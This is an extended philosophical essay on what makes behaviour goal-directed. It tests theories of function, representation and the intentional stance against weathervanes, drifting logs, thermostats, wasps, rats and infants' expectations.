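Natural selection can satisfy the "because" clause without any foresight. Suppose that one zebrafish larva in a thousand inherits a tendency to turn upstream, and that these larvae leave 1% more offspring than the others because the current washes fewer of them away. If we ignore the complications of sexual inheritance, the ratio of turners to non-turners grows by a factor of 1.01 in each generation:

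ratio after n generations = (1/999) × 1.01ⁿ

The ratio reaches 1 after about 694 generations. Half the larvae then turn upstream, and so many do because turning kept their ancestors in place. Philosophers call this account of function the selected effects theory. Garson, who defends it, uses the example of zebra stripes. When biologists say that the function of the stripes is to deter biting flies, they are proposing an explanation of why zebras have stripes.

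Selection can give even drifting a function. A wild coconut has a thick husk that keeps it afloat, and ocean currents may carry it to another island, where it can take root. Like the log, it does not steer and does no work. But if palms have buoyant coconuts because earlier ones reached land and grew, the function of the coconut's floating is dispersal. A behaviour can therefore have a function and still be only a mechanical response.

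The word "because" in the formula can refer to why a kind of thing exists or to why one such thing behaves as it does on a particular occasion. The history of coconuts explains why some things float in this way, but not why this coconut turned left at a reef this morning. Bauer quotes an objection of this kind from the philosopher Fred Dretske, about plants that change colour "in order to" attract pollinators. Dretske argued that such a plant would change colour whether or not any pollinators came. Similarly, the vane would turn even if nobody ever looked at it. In both cases, the result explains why a thing of this kind exists, but plays no part in producing a particular turn or colour change.

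### Leaks and crystals

The standard counterexample to Wright's formula is in Christopher Boorse's *Wright on functions* (1976). A scientist connects a laser to a chlorine supply with a rubber hose, which springs a leak. He notices the leak, but the gas knocks him unconscious before he can mend it. The leak releases gas, and it is still there because it releases gas, since he would otherwise have mended it. Wright's formula therefore implies that the leak's function is to release gas, which is absurd.

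Something similar could happen to the log. Philosophers have discussed a stick that drifts against a rock and creates a backwash that pins it there. The stick stays because lying against the rock produces the backwash, but it does not lie there for the sake of producing it.

These counterexamples refute the bare formula, but a defender can exclude both by requiring design or selection, since nobody designed the leak or the stick's position, and neither spread by outdoing rivals. Bedau (1991), in *Can Biological Teleology Be Naturalized?*, replies with a population of crystals that undergoes natural selection in a lifeless world. The crystals might grow, break and seed new crystals with the same flaws, so flaws that made them break more easily would become more common. Bedau denies that anything in this world has a function.

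The crystals are a less convincing counterexample than the leaking hose, because few people have firm opinions about evolving crystals. Biologists readily say that the proteins on a virus's surface have the function of attaching it to a cell, although many doubt that a virus is alive. Someone who accepts this might accept that the crystals' flaws have functions too. Bedau could answer that viruses exist only among living things, but he would then need to explain why that matters.

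Bauer raises the more general difficulty that the survival of some lineages and not others does not obviously mean the survivors have succeeded at anything. The moon's gravity, unlike its magnetic field, explains the tides, but nobody concludes that the purpose of the moon's gravity is to make tides. Bauer quotes William James, who thought that in physical terms survival is merely a consequence of an animal's reactions, and that it becomes an end only when some intelligence, perhaps the animal's own, treats it as one. If James was right, the history of selection explains why larvae turn upstream but not why they ought to.

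### Value for some being

Bedau thinks goal-directed behaviour must also involve value. On his view, a marble in a bowl and a pendulum lack goals because their return to equilibrium need not benefit anything. A woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and a steam engine's governor benefits the people who use the engine.

Bedau tests this by giving the marble a beneficiary. In one example, a creature's organ of balance is a marble in a bowl. The creature keeps its balance as long as the marble stays at the bottom, so the marble's behaviour is good for the creature. In another, people set a bowl and marble on a surface and watch the marble to find out how stable the surface is. The marble obeys the same laws of motion as before, but in both cases it now has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system. Since its dynamics have not changed, Bedau concludes that they cannot be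 what the original marble lacked.

One could object that Bedau has added more than value, because he has also put the marble inside a larger and more complicated system, such as an animal or a person. He replies that complexity alone would not make the system goal-directed. A solar system with many planets, rings and moons might contain a simple equilibrium system, and neither system would need to have a goal.

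This shows that complicated surroundings are not enough, but an animal differs from a solar system in more than complexity and value. Bedau's imaginary organ is much like the grains in a prawn's ears, which trigger the muscles that right its body. The creature and the person with the instrument both use the marble's position as a signal, but nothing in the solar system does. So Bedau's examples do not show whether the goal comes from the benefit or from the control.

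A log that drifts down a river to the sea benefits any shipworms (wood-boring clams) that settle in it, but it doesn't drift there because of that benefit. A benefit alone is not enough to give a behaviour a function, and Bedau claims only that value is part of what the marble lacks. The natural solution is to combine his proposal with Wright's, so that a behaviour must occur because of an effect that is good for someone. This excludes the shipworms' log, and also the leaking hose unless someone gains from the leak.

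It is also unclear whether a goal always requires a benefit. Loeb's marine worms stayed in their glass tubes while the sunlight killed them, and people knowingly pursue things that harm them. Bedau could say that staying in a burrow is usually good for such worms, and that people benefit from getting what they want even if it harms them in other ways. The reply about the worms is plausible, but the reply about people makes the requirement nearly empty, because people would then benefit from achieving any goal.

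### Circularity, facts and values

For Bedau, something is good for a being only if the being has interests of its own. Water is good for a plant because it promotes the plant's survival and flourishing, although the plant has no attitude to water. A bathtub vortex also needs water to keep going, but water isn't good for it, because a vortex has no interests. A weathervane has no interests either, so its turning can benefit only the people who look at it.

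Bedau explains goals and functions by what is good. Some philosophers explain what is good for a thing by its natural function, so combining the two theories could be circular. Bedau replies that this problem arises only for people who hold that theory of value, and that even for them it depends on the details of both theories. Even if the theories were circular, they could still be informative, because people can understand what a purpose is without having noticed its connection with value.

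The last point is fair, but Bedau can't easily avoid the circle. He needs a reason why drying out is bad for a plant and not for a puddle. The most natural one is that the plant's roots, leaves and stem are for keeping it alive, but "for" is the word he set out to explain. Bedau accepts that a full answer would require a theory of value, which he does not offer.

Another charge against Bedau is that he mixes facts with values. The environmental philosopher J. Baird Callicott held that nature contains no values and observers project them onto it. If so, a theory that bases goals on value would seem to remove goals from nature too. Bedau replies that he claims only that purpose and value are linked, so if value is a projection, purpose is too. He adds that the value is not moral. Botanists can observe whether a plant is healthier with more water without deciding whether its health is just or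 fair. He also notes that philosophers no longer agree on how to separate facts from values.

The point about health is his best reply. He is also willing to let purpose be a projection, which fits badly with his earlier argument that undiscovered organisms still have goals. To keep that argument, he needs living things to have interests that do not depend on observers.

### Systems that keep themselves going

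On the organisational view, such interests arise because a living body, unlike a stone, decays unless it keeps working. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, base norms on this need to keep working. The heart has the function of pumping blood because the other organs depend on it and it depends on them. The body's current needs also determine how fast it should pump. Unlike the selected effects theory, this account requires no history, so a bacterium that formed by pure chance would have functions from its first minute.

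Turning protects the vane, but the vane does not depend on its own activity in the way an animal does. In a gale of 30 m/s, the tail of the example vane would take a force of about 30 newtons if held broadside to the wind, and far less edge-on, so a vane that turns may well outlast one that has rusted in place. But it would last longer still in a shed, where it would never turn. The same goes for the yacht, which is safer with its bow to the waves but safest ashore, and for the log, which might last longer on a gravel bar than in the sea.

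A whirlpool is harder to exclude, because it helps to prolong itself a little. A strong vortex with a core of air partly blocks the drain, so the bath empties more slowly. A candle flame does much more to sustain itself. Its heat melts the wax and vaporises the liquid that the wick draws up, and this vapour burns. The hot gas rises and pulls in fresh air from below. If helping to keep itself in existence is enough to give a system a goal, the flame has one, and the rising gas has the function of supplying oxygen.

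Barandiaran and Rama group vortices with the simpler structures that a flow of energy maintains. Living things, they say, also produce their own parts and actively separate themselves from their surroundings, for example with a membrane. This excludes the flame, which makes neither its wax nor its wick. But the reason for the extra requirement is less clear. If a system has something to lose because it needs to keep going, then so does a flame, which needs to keep going as much as a bacterium does. Producing one's own parts seems to be a mark of life, but that doesn't show that only living things can have anything at stake.

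Reproduction causes a different problem. A Pacific salmon swims hundreds of kilometres upstream, spawns and dies. The journey looks purposeful, yet it helps to kill the fish. A defender of the account could say that the system is the whole line of descent, which the journey does maintain, but the account would then need the history that it was supposed to do without.

### From staying alive to pursuing a goal

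Barandiaran and Rama describe an animal's habits as a network that maintains itself much as a body does. They place particular goals within this network, rather than explaining every action directly by the need to stay alive. They also reject the idea that a goal is simply an attractor. If it were, a system would reach its goal wherever it ended up, so no creature could ever fail, and the chief goal of every living thing would be to die.

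Instead they set conditions on how a behaviour begins, proceeds and ends. The goal must shape the behaviour from the start, so someone who finds a 50-euro note on the pavement was not walking in order to find it. The agent must be able to compensate for disturbances or switch to another method. Their example is a party guest who wants ginger ale, finds none in the fridge or the pantry, and tries a shop and then a café. An agent that succeeds should move on to something else, and one that fails should adjust, try another method or change its goal. Endless repetition regardless of the result does not count as goal-directed.

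The vane corrects for gusts but cannot correct in any other way when a peg blocks it. The log resembles the walker, since reaching the sea does not make its earlier drifting a search for the sea. When there is no fuel, the thermostat keeps signalling for heat, much like a faulty washing machine that keeps repeating the same cycle, which is one of Barandiaran and Rama's examples.

Barandiaran and Rama apply these conditions to a well-known mistake that infants make at 8 to 12 months. An adult hides a toy in place A several times, and each time the infant finds it. The adult then hides it in place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant reaches for A. The mistake is more likely the more often the toy has been at A, and infants who stand up for the B trials do much better. Barandiaran and Rama explain that the infant's habit of reaching no longer serves the goal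 of finding the toy. On this explanation, the reach is a mistake because it fails to meet the infant's own goal. A defender of selected effects could say instead that it is a mistake because searching evolved for finding hidden things, so the experiment does not decide between the two theories.

### The same function under different control

Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, distinguishes the extrinsic purpose of an artefact, which comes from its maker or user, from the intrinsic purpose of an organism, which comes from its own activity. He argues that artefacts have functions only because they contribute to the goals of agents. This account fits the weathervane, whose turning serves the farmer's goal of knowing the wind's direction. It also explains why the company's log has a destination and the fallen log does not.

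| Behaviour | Does it occur because of its result? | Whom does it benefit? | Does it help a living system to survive? | Is there a separate sensor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vane turns into the wind | yes, by design | its owner | no | no |
| Turbine turns into the wind | yes, by design | its owner | no | yes |
| Yacht swings to its anchor | yes, if the crew anchored by the bow for this reason | the crew | no | no |
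| Fallen log drifts to the sea | no | shipworms, by accident | no | no |
| Company's log drifts to the mill | yes, by human choice | the mill's owners | no | no |
| Coconut drifts to an island | yes, by selection | the young palm | yes | no |
| Zebrafish larva turns upstream | yes, by selection | the larva | yes | yes |

The vane and the turbine differ only in the last column, as do the coconut and the larva. Wright's account explains why a behaviour exists, Bedau's identifies who benefits from it, and the organisational view offers a reason why an organism can benefit from anything. None of these accounts shows whether a sensor or a direct push produces the movement. Barandiaran and Rama come closest, because they specify how behaviour must respond to success and failure. But they deliberately leave open what inside the agent makes this possible, and allow that it might be a set of dispositions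 or a representation of a future state.

Wright's formula also has trouble when an agent is wrong about the facts. Suppose Romeo climbs the wall an hour after Juliet has left for Mantua. Climbing no longer tends to bring him to her, so condition (i) fails, but he is still climbing in order to reach her. He climbs because he thinks she is there, and not because climbing leads to her, since it doesn't.

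## Representation: acting on information about the goal

Romeo's belief that Juliet is behind the wall is a state inside him, so it can make him climb whether or not she is there. The belief is a representation, which is an internal state that stands for something, guides action and can be wrong. If goal-directed behaviour depends on representations, an agent can search for something that isn't there because it represents it as being there.

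It is harder to explain how a physical state can stand for anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives an argument often credited to Franz Brentano, though the credit may belong more to a later philosopher, Roderick Chisholm. If water runs down a hill, both the water and the hill must exist, but a person can hope to meet a unicorn even though there are none. So being about something cannot simply be a physical relation between a thought and its object. Fred Dretske tried to explain thought by starting with a simpler relation that holds only between things that exist.

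### What a weathervane indicates

Dretske called this relation indication. A state R indicates a condition C if

P(C | R) = 1

as long as certain background conditions hold. In words, given R, C is certain. If a vane turns freely and there is enough wind to move it, then whenever it points west the wind is from the west, so its heading indicates the wind's direction. The relation depends on local circumstances. In one of Dretske's examples, a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door until people start making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels begin to ring them.

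Indication already has something in common with thought. Someone can believe that Peter Parker is a student and deny that Spiderman is, although they are the same person. According to *Dretske's Compass*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, Dretske used this feature of belief to argue that even a compass has a basic kind of "aboutness". The same argument would apply to a vane. If a pub is due west of the barn, a vane pointing west also points at the pub, but it indicates only the wind, since it would point the same way if the pub were not there.

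But indication can't be false. A vane whose bent tail always leaves it 5° clockwise of the wind still indicates the wind's direction, because a heading of 275° always goes with a wind from 270°. Only a farmer who doesn't know about the bend will get the direction wrong. To allow for error, Dretske added the idea of function. A state represents a condition if its function is to indicate that condition, and it can fail to perform that function. The blacksmith made the pointer to show where the wind comes from, so the bent vane misrepresents the wind.

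By this standard the vane represents something, but only for people. The farmer looks at it to decide whether to bring in the hay, while the vane makes no use of its own heading. Likewise, a passing sailor may work out the direction of the tide from an anchored yacht's heading, and a hydrologist may work out how fast a river flows from the speed of a log, but neither the yacht nor the log uses this information. In Dretske's fuller account, a state becomes a representation for the system itself when it is recruited to cause a bodily movement because of what it indicates. The yacht's autopilot comes closer to this, since it steers by the reading from its vane, though an engineer set it up to do so.

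The further the vane is out of line with the wind, the harder the wind turns it back, but the vane has no separate reading of its misalignment. A reading could be wrong, for example if it gave 10° when the true angle was 20°, but the misalignment is the true angle, so it can't be inaccurate.

### The bacteria and the bar magnet

Dretske chose magnetic bacteria as a natural case of error, with no designer or reader involved. Magnetic crystals inside these cells align them with the earth's field, which slopes downwards to the north in the northern hemisphere. Oxygen is poisonous to the species Dretske had in mind, and cells that swim north along the field reach deep sediment, where there is little of it. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to the surface, where they die. The crystals then seem to misrepresent the direction of safety.

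Whether this is an error depends on what the alignment of the crystals represents. The alignment is false near the magnet if it represents the direction of oxygen-free water, but true if it represents the direction of the local magnetic field, in which case the bacteria were merely unlucky. Their evolutionary history doesn't settle which it represents, because ancestral cells found safe water by following the local field, so selection favoured both.

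A second way of detecting safe water, such as a sense of light, wouldn't remove the difficulty, because the state might then represent "local magnetic north or dim light". Dretske therefore suggested that only a creature that can keep learning new signs of a thing represents the thing itself, because no fixed list of signs could then be what it represents instead. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so the list is eventually fixed. The requirement also seems to rule out error in senses that an animal has from birth, which is a serious drawback.

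Ruth Millikan looks instead at how the organism uses the state. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, another set of course notes, asks what use a bacterium would have for knowing where north is. The alignment helped its ancestors only when it led them away from oxygen, so on Millikan's theory the alignment represents oxygen-free water, and the bar magnet does cause an error. Similarly, a frog that snaps at any small, dark, moving thing represents it as food, because snapping helped frogs only when they caught food.

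This gives the answer Dretske wanted, but it has odd results in other cases. Paul Pietroski imagined colour-blind creatures called kimu. Some of them inherit a brain state that red things trigger, and they enjoy being in it. Every morning they climb a hill to look at something red, and so escape the predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of predators, and she accepts this result. Yet a kimu would happily walk into a pack of predators to reach a red flag. It seems much more natural to say that it wants to see red and knows nothing about predators. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a consensus that none of the many attempted solutions to the problem is convincing.

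The bacteria are a poor test case because the magnet physically turns the cell, so it acts more like a jet of air on a weathervane than like a false reading in a wind turbine. The usual explanation of what the alignment is for may also be incomplete. Biologists reported in 2006 that some bacteria in a Massachusetts salt pond swim towards magnetic south, which on that explanation should take them the wrong way. Many of these species also sense oxygen, and this is a better candidate for representation because a chemical signal changes how the cell swims without pushing it anywhere.

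Other philosophers apply a stricter standard. Sims, in *A Continuum of Intentionality*, describes Tyler Burge's view that a perception must be accurate or inaccurate in a sense that goes beyond helping or harming survival. Burge tentatively concludes that perception extends as far as spiders. Sims prefers to rank organisms on a scale by how far into the future their internal states can be directed.

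### One goal, many mechanisms

We can approach the question without first deciding what any internal state represents. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, asks when goals and beliefs are worth mentioning at all. We could say that a thermostat "wants" the room to be at 68°F and "thinks" that closing its switch will bring this about. We could also say that the switch closes at 66° and opens at 70°. The second description covers everything the first does, and it involves a single mechanism. Bennett argues that in such a case the description in terms of goals is false and we should drop it.

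He calls his requirement the unity condition. A system has a goal only if some class of its behaviour falls under a single goal and not under any single mechanical rule. An animal hunting for food may run, dig, swim or keep still in response to a sight, a smell or a sound. These episodes have no stimulus or movement in common. They belong together because in each one the animal had evidence that a certain movement would get it food, and made that movement. Someone who knows this can predict that the animal will go after a rabbit *somehow*, which would be very hard to predict from a list of its nerves and muscles.

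Under this condition, Bennett thinks we should conclude that a chameleon shooting out its tongue at a fly does not want the fly, even though it seems to, if a single mechanism links the fly's position to the tongue's movement. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature could surely want flies even if it had only one way of catching them. Bennett replies that such a creature meets the condition if it makes its one kind of movement in response to many different clues, but that we have little reason to credit it with thoughts if it responds to only one kind of stimulus. This seems right, although "little reason" is weaker than Bennett's claim that an explanation in terms of thoughts would be false.

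The weathervane fails for the same reason as the thermostat. A single rule about air pushing on a tail covers every turn it makes. Wind and current both push on the anchored vessel, but the same rule applies to each, and the vessel turns until the turning forces cancel. The log's movements are more varied. On its way to the sea, it slides past a rock, circles out of an eddy, and floats off a gravel bar when the river floods. But "it goes where the water takes it" covers all of these movements. It also covers the logs that end up in a jam or behind a dam, which "it is heading for the sea" does not.

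One objection is that the condition can give any result we like, because the number of mechanisms depends on how finely we count them. Drag in open water, pressure beside a rock and buoyancy in a flood could count as three mechanisms that move the log. The thermostat could have two, one for closing the switch and one for opening it. On the other hand, everything an animal does could count as the work of one mechanism, in which nerve cells activate muscles.

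Bennett counts one mechanism wherever all the inputs are of one sensory kind and all the outputs are of one kind of movement, even if the settings vary. A chameleon that can aim in a hundred directions therefore has one mechanism. Two mechanisms may also share most of their parts. This rule deals with the thermostat, but it leaves unclear what counts as one "kind". Bennett says that whether the smells of a rabbit and a hare are of the same kind depends on how they strike the animal, which an observer may have no easy way to find out. He also accepts that the condition is a matter of degree. A heating system with a boiler, fans and motorised blinds, and with sensors for heat, sunlight and people, would presumably partly meet it. The objection shows that nobody can count mechanisms exactly, but there is still a difference between a thermostat and an animal with thousands of them.

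Bennett later found a gap in his own argument. Suppose Joe hates forty cities for forty unrelated reasons, and all forty happen to elect their councils by ward. The pattern is real, but it gives us no reason to expect him to hate the next such city. Similarly, many mechanisms might serve one goal by coincidence, and then the goal would explain nothing. Something must explain why they are all in one body, such as evolution, design or the animal's ability to learn what works.

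The log does not meet this requirement, however finely we distinguish the ways it gets past obstacles. If an animal has caught rabbits in ten ways, we can reasonably expect it to find an eleventh, but a log's having got past ten rocks gives us no reason to think it will get past a dam.

### Spoiling the reward

Learning also makes a stricter test possible. Many psychologists call an action goal-directed only if it depends on both the current value of its outcome to the animal and the animal's belief that the action causes that outcome. Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson set out both conditions in 1990. A hungry rat pressing a lever for food may appear to meet these conditions without doing so. Past rewards could simply have strengthened its tendency to press when it sees the lever, and it could then press without any thought of food.

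Christopher Adams and Dickinson separated these explanations in experiments published in 1981. They gave hungry rats two kinds of food pellet, one of sugar and one of a mixed diet. Each rat earned one kind by pressing a lever and got the other free, regardless of what it did. The experimenters then removed the lever and injected the rats with lithium chloride after they ate one of the foods, which made them ill and gave them an aversion to that food. For one group this was the food they had earned, and for the other it was the free food. Finally, the experimenters returned the lever, but pressing it no longer produced anything.

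The rats that had come to dislike the food they used to earn pressed the lever less than the others. Illness alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill. Nor could the rats have learned during the test that pressing led to food they now disliked, because no pellets arrived. They had learned separately that pressing produced these pellets and that the pellets were bad, and they must have combined the two. This is good evidence that a representation of the food was guiding the pressing. A rat with only a tendency to press at the sight of a lever would have pressed as much as before.

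Longer training changed the result. Adams reported in 1982 that rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after being put off the food, while rats that had earned 500 kept pressing even though they would no longer eat it. Both groups would have looked the same to an observer during training, so the appearance of an action is a poor guide to whether it is goal-directed or a habit.

Habit formation depends on more than the number of rewards. In 1983 Dickinson and colleagues found that rats were more likely to form habits when rewards became available at intervals of time than when they depended on the number of presses. Two years later Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla trained rats on two actions that earned two different foods, and the rats remained sensitive to the spoiling of a food even after long training. Having to keep track of which action earns which food may prevent a habit from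 taking over.

Evidence for the same shift in people is weak. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues had volunteers press buttons for sweets or savoury snacks, then eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those trained for three days carried on. But in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits through longer training, and a later joint study by four laboratories found no overall effect of the amount of training. People may still form habits but usually have enough time in a laboratory to override them. Robert Hardwick and colleagues had participants practise matching keys to symbols for several days, then changed some of the pairs. With time to think, participants pressed the new keys, but when they had to respond very fast they often fell back on the old ones.

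The second condition, about belief, can fail even when an animal obviously wants the outcome. In 1986 Wayne Hershberger put chicks in a runway with a bowl of food that retreated at twice their speed when they ran towards it and caught up with them when they ran away. The chicks kept chasing the bowl, so their running did not depend on whether it brought them closer to the food.

Such a test can't be applied to a weathervane. The experimenter would first have to make facing the wind less valuable to the vane, but facing the wind has value only to the farmer. The experimenter would then have to let the vane act while withholding the outcome, as Adams and Dickinson did with the lever and the pellets. But the wind that turns the vane is also the wind it ends up facing, so removing it would stop the turning too. Moreover, the vane has learned nothing that a test could reveal. It would be misleading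 to say that the vane fails the test as a rat does after earning 500 pellets, because that rat would probably have passed if tested earlier.

The thermostat responds to a change in its goal, but not to a change in what its action does. Turning the dial down to 12° is a little like spoiling the food, and the boiler stops at once, without further training. But if an electrician connects the thermostat's switch to an air conditioner by mistake, closing the switch makes the room colder, and the thermostat will keep it closed indefinitely, much as the chicks kept chasing the bowl.

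### The wasp and the cricket

The best-known example of behaviour that only seems intelligent comes from a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in, apparently to check that all is well. She then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is in the burrow, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in again to check. According to the story, one experimenter did this forty times and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in.

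Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced this anecdote to its source. Cognitive scientists know it mainly through Douglas Hofstadter, who coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless routines, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Both took it from Dean Wooldridge, an engineer who told it in 1963 without naming the experimenter. Wooldridge had probably read it in a popular work on biology, where the same paragraph then describes a wasp that did change her routine.

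The French naturalist Henri Fabre ran the experiment and published his results in 1879. One wasp did repeat the routine forty times, but wasps of the same species in another colony dragged the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. Fabre, who believed that God had fixed the instincts of each species, treated these wasps as exceptions. Later observers also got mixed results.

| Observer | Wasp | What happened when the prey kept moving |
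|---|---|---|
| Fabre, first colony | yellow-winged *Sphex* | one wasp repeated her check 40 times |
| Fabre, second colony | yellow-winged *Sphex* | wasps changed their routine, the first after 2 or 3 rounds |
| George and Elizabeth Peckham, 1900 | an American *Sphex* | one wasp changed after 4, 4 and 7 rounds on different days |
| Gerard Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila*, a related genus | up to 20 rounds before a change |
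| Walter Teschner, 1959 | another *Ammophila* | 3 or 4 rounds at most |
| Jane Brockmann, 1985 | the Peckhams' species | 12 of 31 wasps repeated all 15 rounds, and 10 changed sooner |

Of Brockmann's other nine wasps, five gave up looking for their prey and four dropped out for other reasons. Her results are the most systematic, and they support neither side completely. Of the wasps that either changed their routine or finished all fifteen rounds, more than half never changed it. But she stopped there, so her results can't show that any of them would have gone on forever.

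Repeating the visit may also be more useful than it looks. Teschner noticed that some wasps go into the burrow to turn round, so they would have to learn a new way to turn if they skipped the visit. Parasites may get in while the wasp is busy outside, which would make another check worthwhile. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey helped to stop it from getting stuck in the tunnel. On sandy slopes, prey often slides away even when no experimenter moves it. Teschner watched one wasp lose her caterpillar this way six times. On the seventh attempt, the wasp gripped it by the middle, hauled it above the entrance, and held it there with her legs while she turned round.

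Even a wasp that never changed her routine would show only that one short step in her behaviour was rigid. A rat that presses for food it won't eat is also behaving rigidly, and nobody concludes that rats have no goals. Keijzer points out that Baerends's study is far more informative about what wasps can do. Baerends's wasps looked after several nests at once, and began some days by visiting a nest without bringing any food. Baerends changed the number of caterpillars in an artificial plaster nest and found that the wasp adjusted how many more she brought. One visit could affect what she did for the rest of that day and even the next. The wasp is acting on information she picked up hours earlier, which would be wrong if someone emptied the nest after her visit.

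## Interpretation: purpose ascribed by observers

People who retold the digger wasp's story made her look more mechanical than she is. The opposite mistake is at least as easy to make, because people readily see purpose in moving things. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed students a film of about two and a half minutes, in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They made the film by moving cardboard shapes a short distance between exposures.

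The first group, 34 undergraduate women, watched the film twice and had only to write down what happened. All but one described living things, mostly people and in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. The exception used geometric terms until near the end, when she called the large triangle "he". In a second group of 36, half said that two men were fighting over a woman, 35 called the large triangle aggressive or something similar, and 33 said that the disc had gone into the house for safety. This agreement is less impressive, because the second group had been told to treat the shapes as people and was asked why the two triangles fought. A third group of 44 had similar instructions but saw the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, though their stories varied much more.

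Every viewer of Heider and Simmel's film who mentioned the door thought that the shapes moved it, although the door and a shape move together, in contact, and either could be pushing the other. Their explanation was that the shapes also move by themselves elsewhere in the film, while the door never does. Heider and Simmel argued that if the door had moved about alone and the triangle had not, viewers would have seen the door push the triangle.

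This may be why a weathervane can look purposeful. Something pushes both the vane and the door, but the wind is invisible. If smoke made the air visible, the vane would probably look much more like the door. The film is a narrow basis for conclusions about perception in general, since its makers had a fight and a chase in mind. According to *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, many researchers were still using the film 75 years later.

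### What infants expect

Infants also seem to see goals, and experiments have helped to identify the cues they use. An experimenter repeats an event until the infant loses interest, then changes something and measures how long the infant looks, since a longer look suggests surprise. Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, showed infants a small circle that repeatedly reached a large circle by jumping over a rectangle between them. After the rectangle was removed, the small circle either went straight to the large one or jumped as before. The infants looked less at the straight path, although they had never seen it. Infants who had first watched the same jumps with the rectangle out of the way showed no such difference, so the jump was not simply more interesting to look at.

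The infants apparently expected the circle to take the most efficient path available. It is less clear that they credited it with a mind, although the study's title suggests they did. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, proposed that an infant needs to consider only the obstacle and the end state, without ascribing any belief or desire to the circle. This reading seems safer, because nothing in the experiment required the infants to consider what the circle knew.

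*The role of behavioral cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy* (Biro, Csibra and Gergely, 2007) reviews later experiments, which confirmed the main result but gave conflicting results about which things infants credit with goals. Nine-month-olds also expected the straight path. In experiments by Amanda Woodward, a hand repeatedly took one of two toys, and the experimenter then swapped the toys' positions. Infants of six and nine months looked longer when the hand went to the old place and took the other toy, as if they had expected it to reach for the same toy. They showed no such expectation when a rod or a mechanical claw replaced the hand. Other researchers, however, found the expectation at five and a half months for a box that moved by itself. For a wooden rod, six-month-olds needed to see it move by itself, have an obvious effect on the toy and reach it in several different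 ways. Older infants needed only the first two cues.

| Cue | Weathervane | Anchored vessel | Drifting log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts to move by itself | appears to, when the wind shifts | appears to, when the tide turns | sometimes appears to, when rising water lifts it off a bar |
| Changes course near an obstacle | no, it rests against a peg | no, it rests against a jetty | usually, at a rock |
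| Takes an efficient path | mostly, though it overshoots | only if it settles without much swinging | no, it circles in eddies and strands |

In a version of the circle experiment, the infants' rule would pick out even the log as goal-directed at the point where it curves round a rock, because if someone removed the rock, the current would carry the log straight through the place where the rock had been. That would be a mistake if the log has no goal. Infants have some protection against this mistake. Biro and colleagues cite a finding that at ten and twelve months, infants infer a hidden cause when they see movement in an object that has shown no sign of moving itself, just as an adult who sees a vane turn thinks of the wind.

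### Morgan's canon

In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that we should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough to explain it. His fox terrier Tony let himself out into the road by putting his head under the latch of the gate and lifting it. Morgan had watched him learn to do this. The dog spent a long time looking out through the railings in one place after another before he happened to lift the latch. A visitor who had not seen this might have thought that Tony understood latches.

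The rule, now known as Morgan's canon, guards against crediting an animal with too much, but not against crediting it with too little. A researcher who tested only the rats that Adams trained longest would conclude that rats never press levers to get food, and the canon would support that conclusion. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for the refusal to see humanlike traits in animals that have them.

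A lower explanation is not always simpler, since one goal may explain what would otherwise take many separate mechanisms, as Bennett's unity condition implies. Morgan later added that his canon does not exclude a higher explanation when there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher faculty. This addition is sensible, but it reduces the canon to little more than advice to look for that evidence. The canon is not needed for a weathervane, because the wind explains its turning without any mental faculty.

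### The intentional stance

Morgan assumed that an animal either has a faculty or lacks it, whatever anyone says about it. Dennett questioned that assumption and distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. We can take the physical stance and use the laws of physics, or take the design stance and assume that the thing will do what it was designed or evolved to do. Or we can take the intentional stance and treat it as having beliefs and desires and acting rationally on them.

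1. To predict something from the intentional stance, we work out what it ought to believe, given what it has been able to perceive, and what it ought to want, given its needs. We then predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants if those beliefs are true.
2. This method predicts people, many animals and some machines reliably and in detail, even for someone who knows nothing about what is inside them.
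3. To have beliefs and desires is simply to be something that the method predicts reliably and in detail.
4. So the success of the method settles whether a thing has goals, and no further discovery about its insides is needed.

The first two steps are fairly uncontroversial. A chess player facing a computer predicts its moves by asking what would be good for the computer's side, usually with no idea how the program works. The argument depends mainly on the third step, which seems to make goals a mere convenience for whoever makes the prediction.

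Dennett replied that the patterns are real even though observers need the intentional stance to see them. Suppose a picture of 10,000 black or white dots forms regular stripes, except that 100 dots are the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 10,000 bits. Describing the stripes takes a few bits, and giving the positions of the wrong dots takes only about 1,400 more. Dennett counted a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list, and the shorter description exists whether or not anyone notices the stripes.

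Dennett also imagined Martians who could predict every particle in a stockbroker's body. He argued that they would foresee the exact movements the stockbroker made to order some shares, but without the intentional stance they would not see that countless other movements, such as making a phone call or writing a note, would have placed the same order.

A difficulty with the method is that it could apply to everything. Dennett's example was a lectern, which we could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. The description correctly predicts that the lectern won't move. Dennett rejected it because it adds no predictive power. We already knew that the lectern would stay put, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

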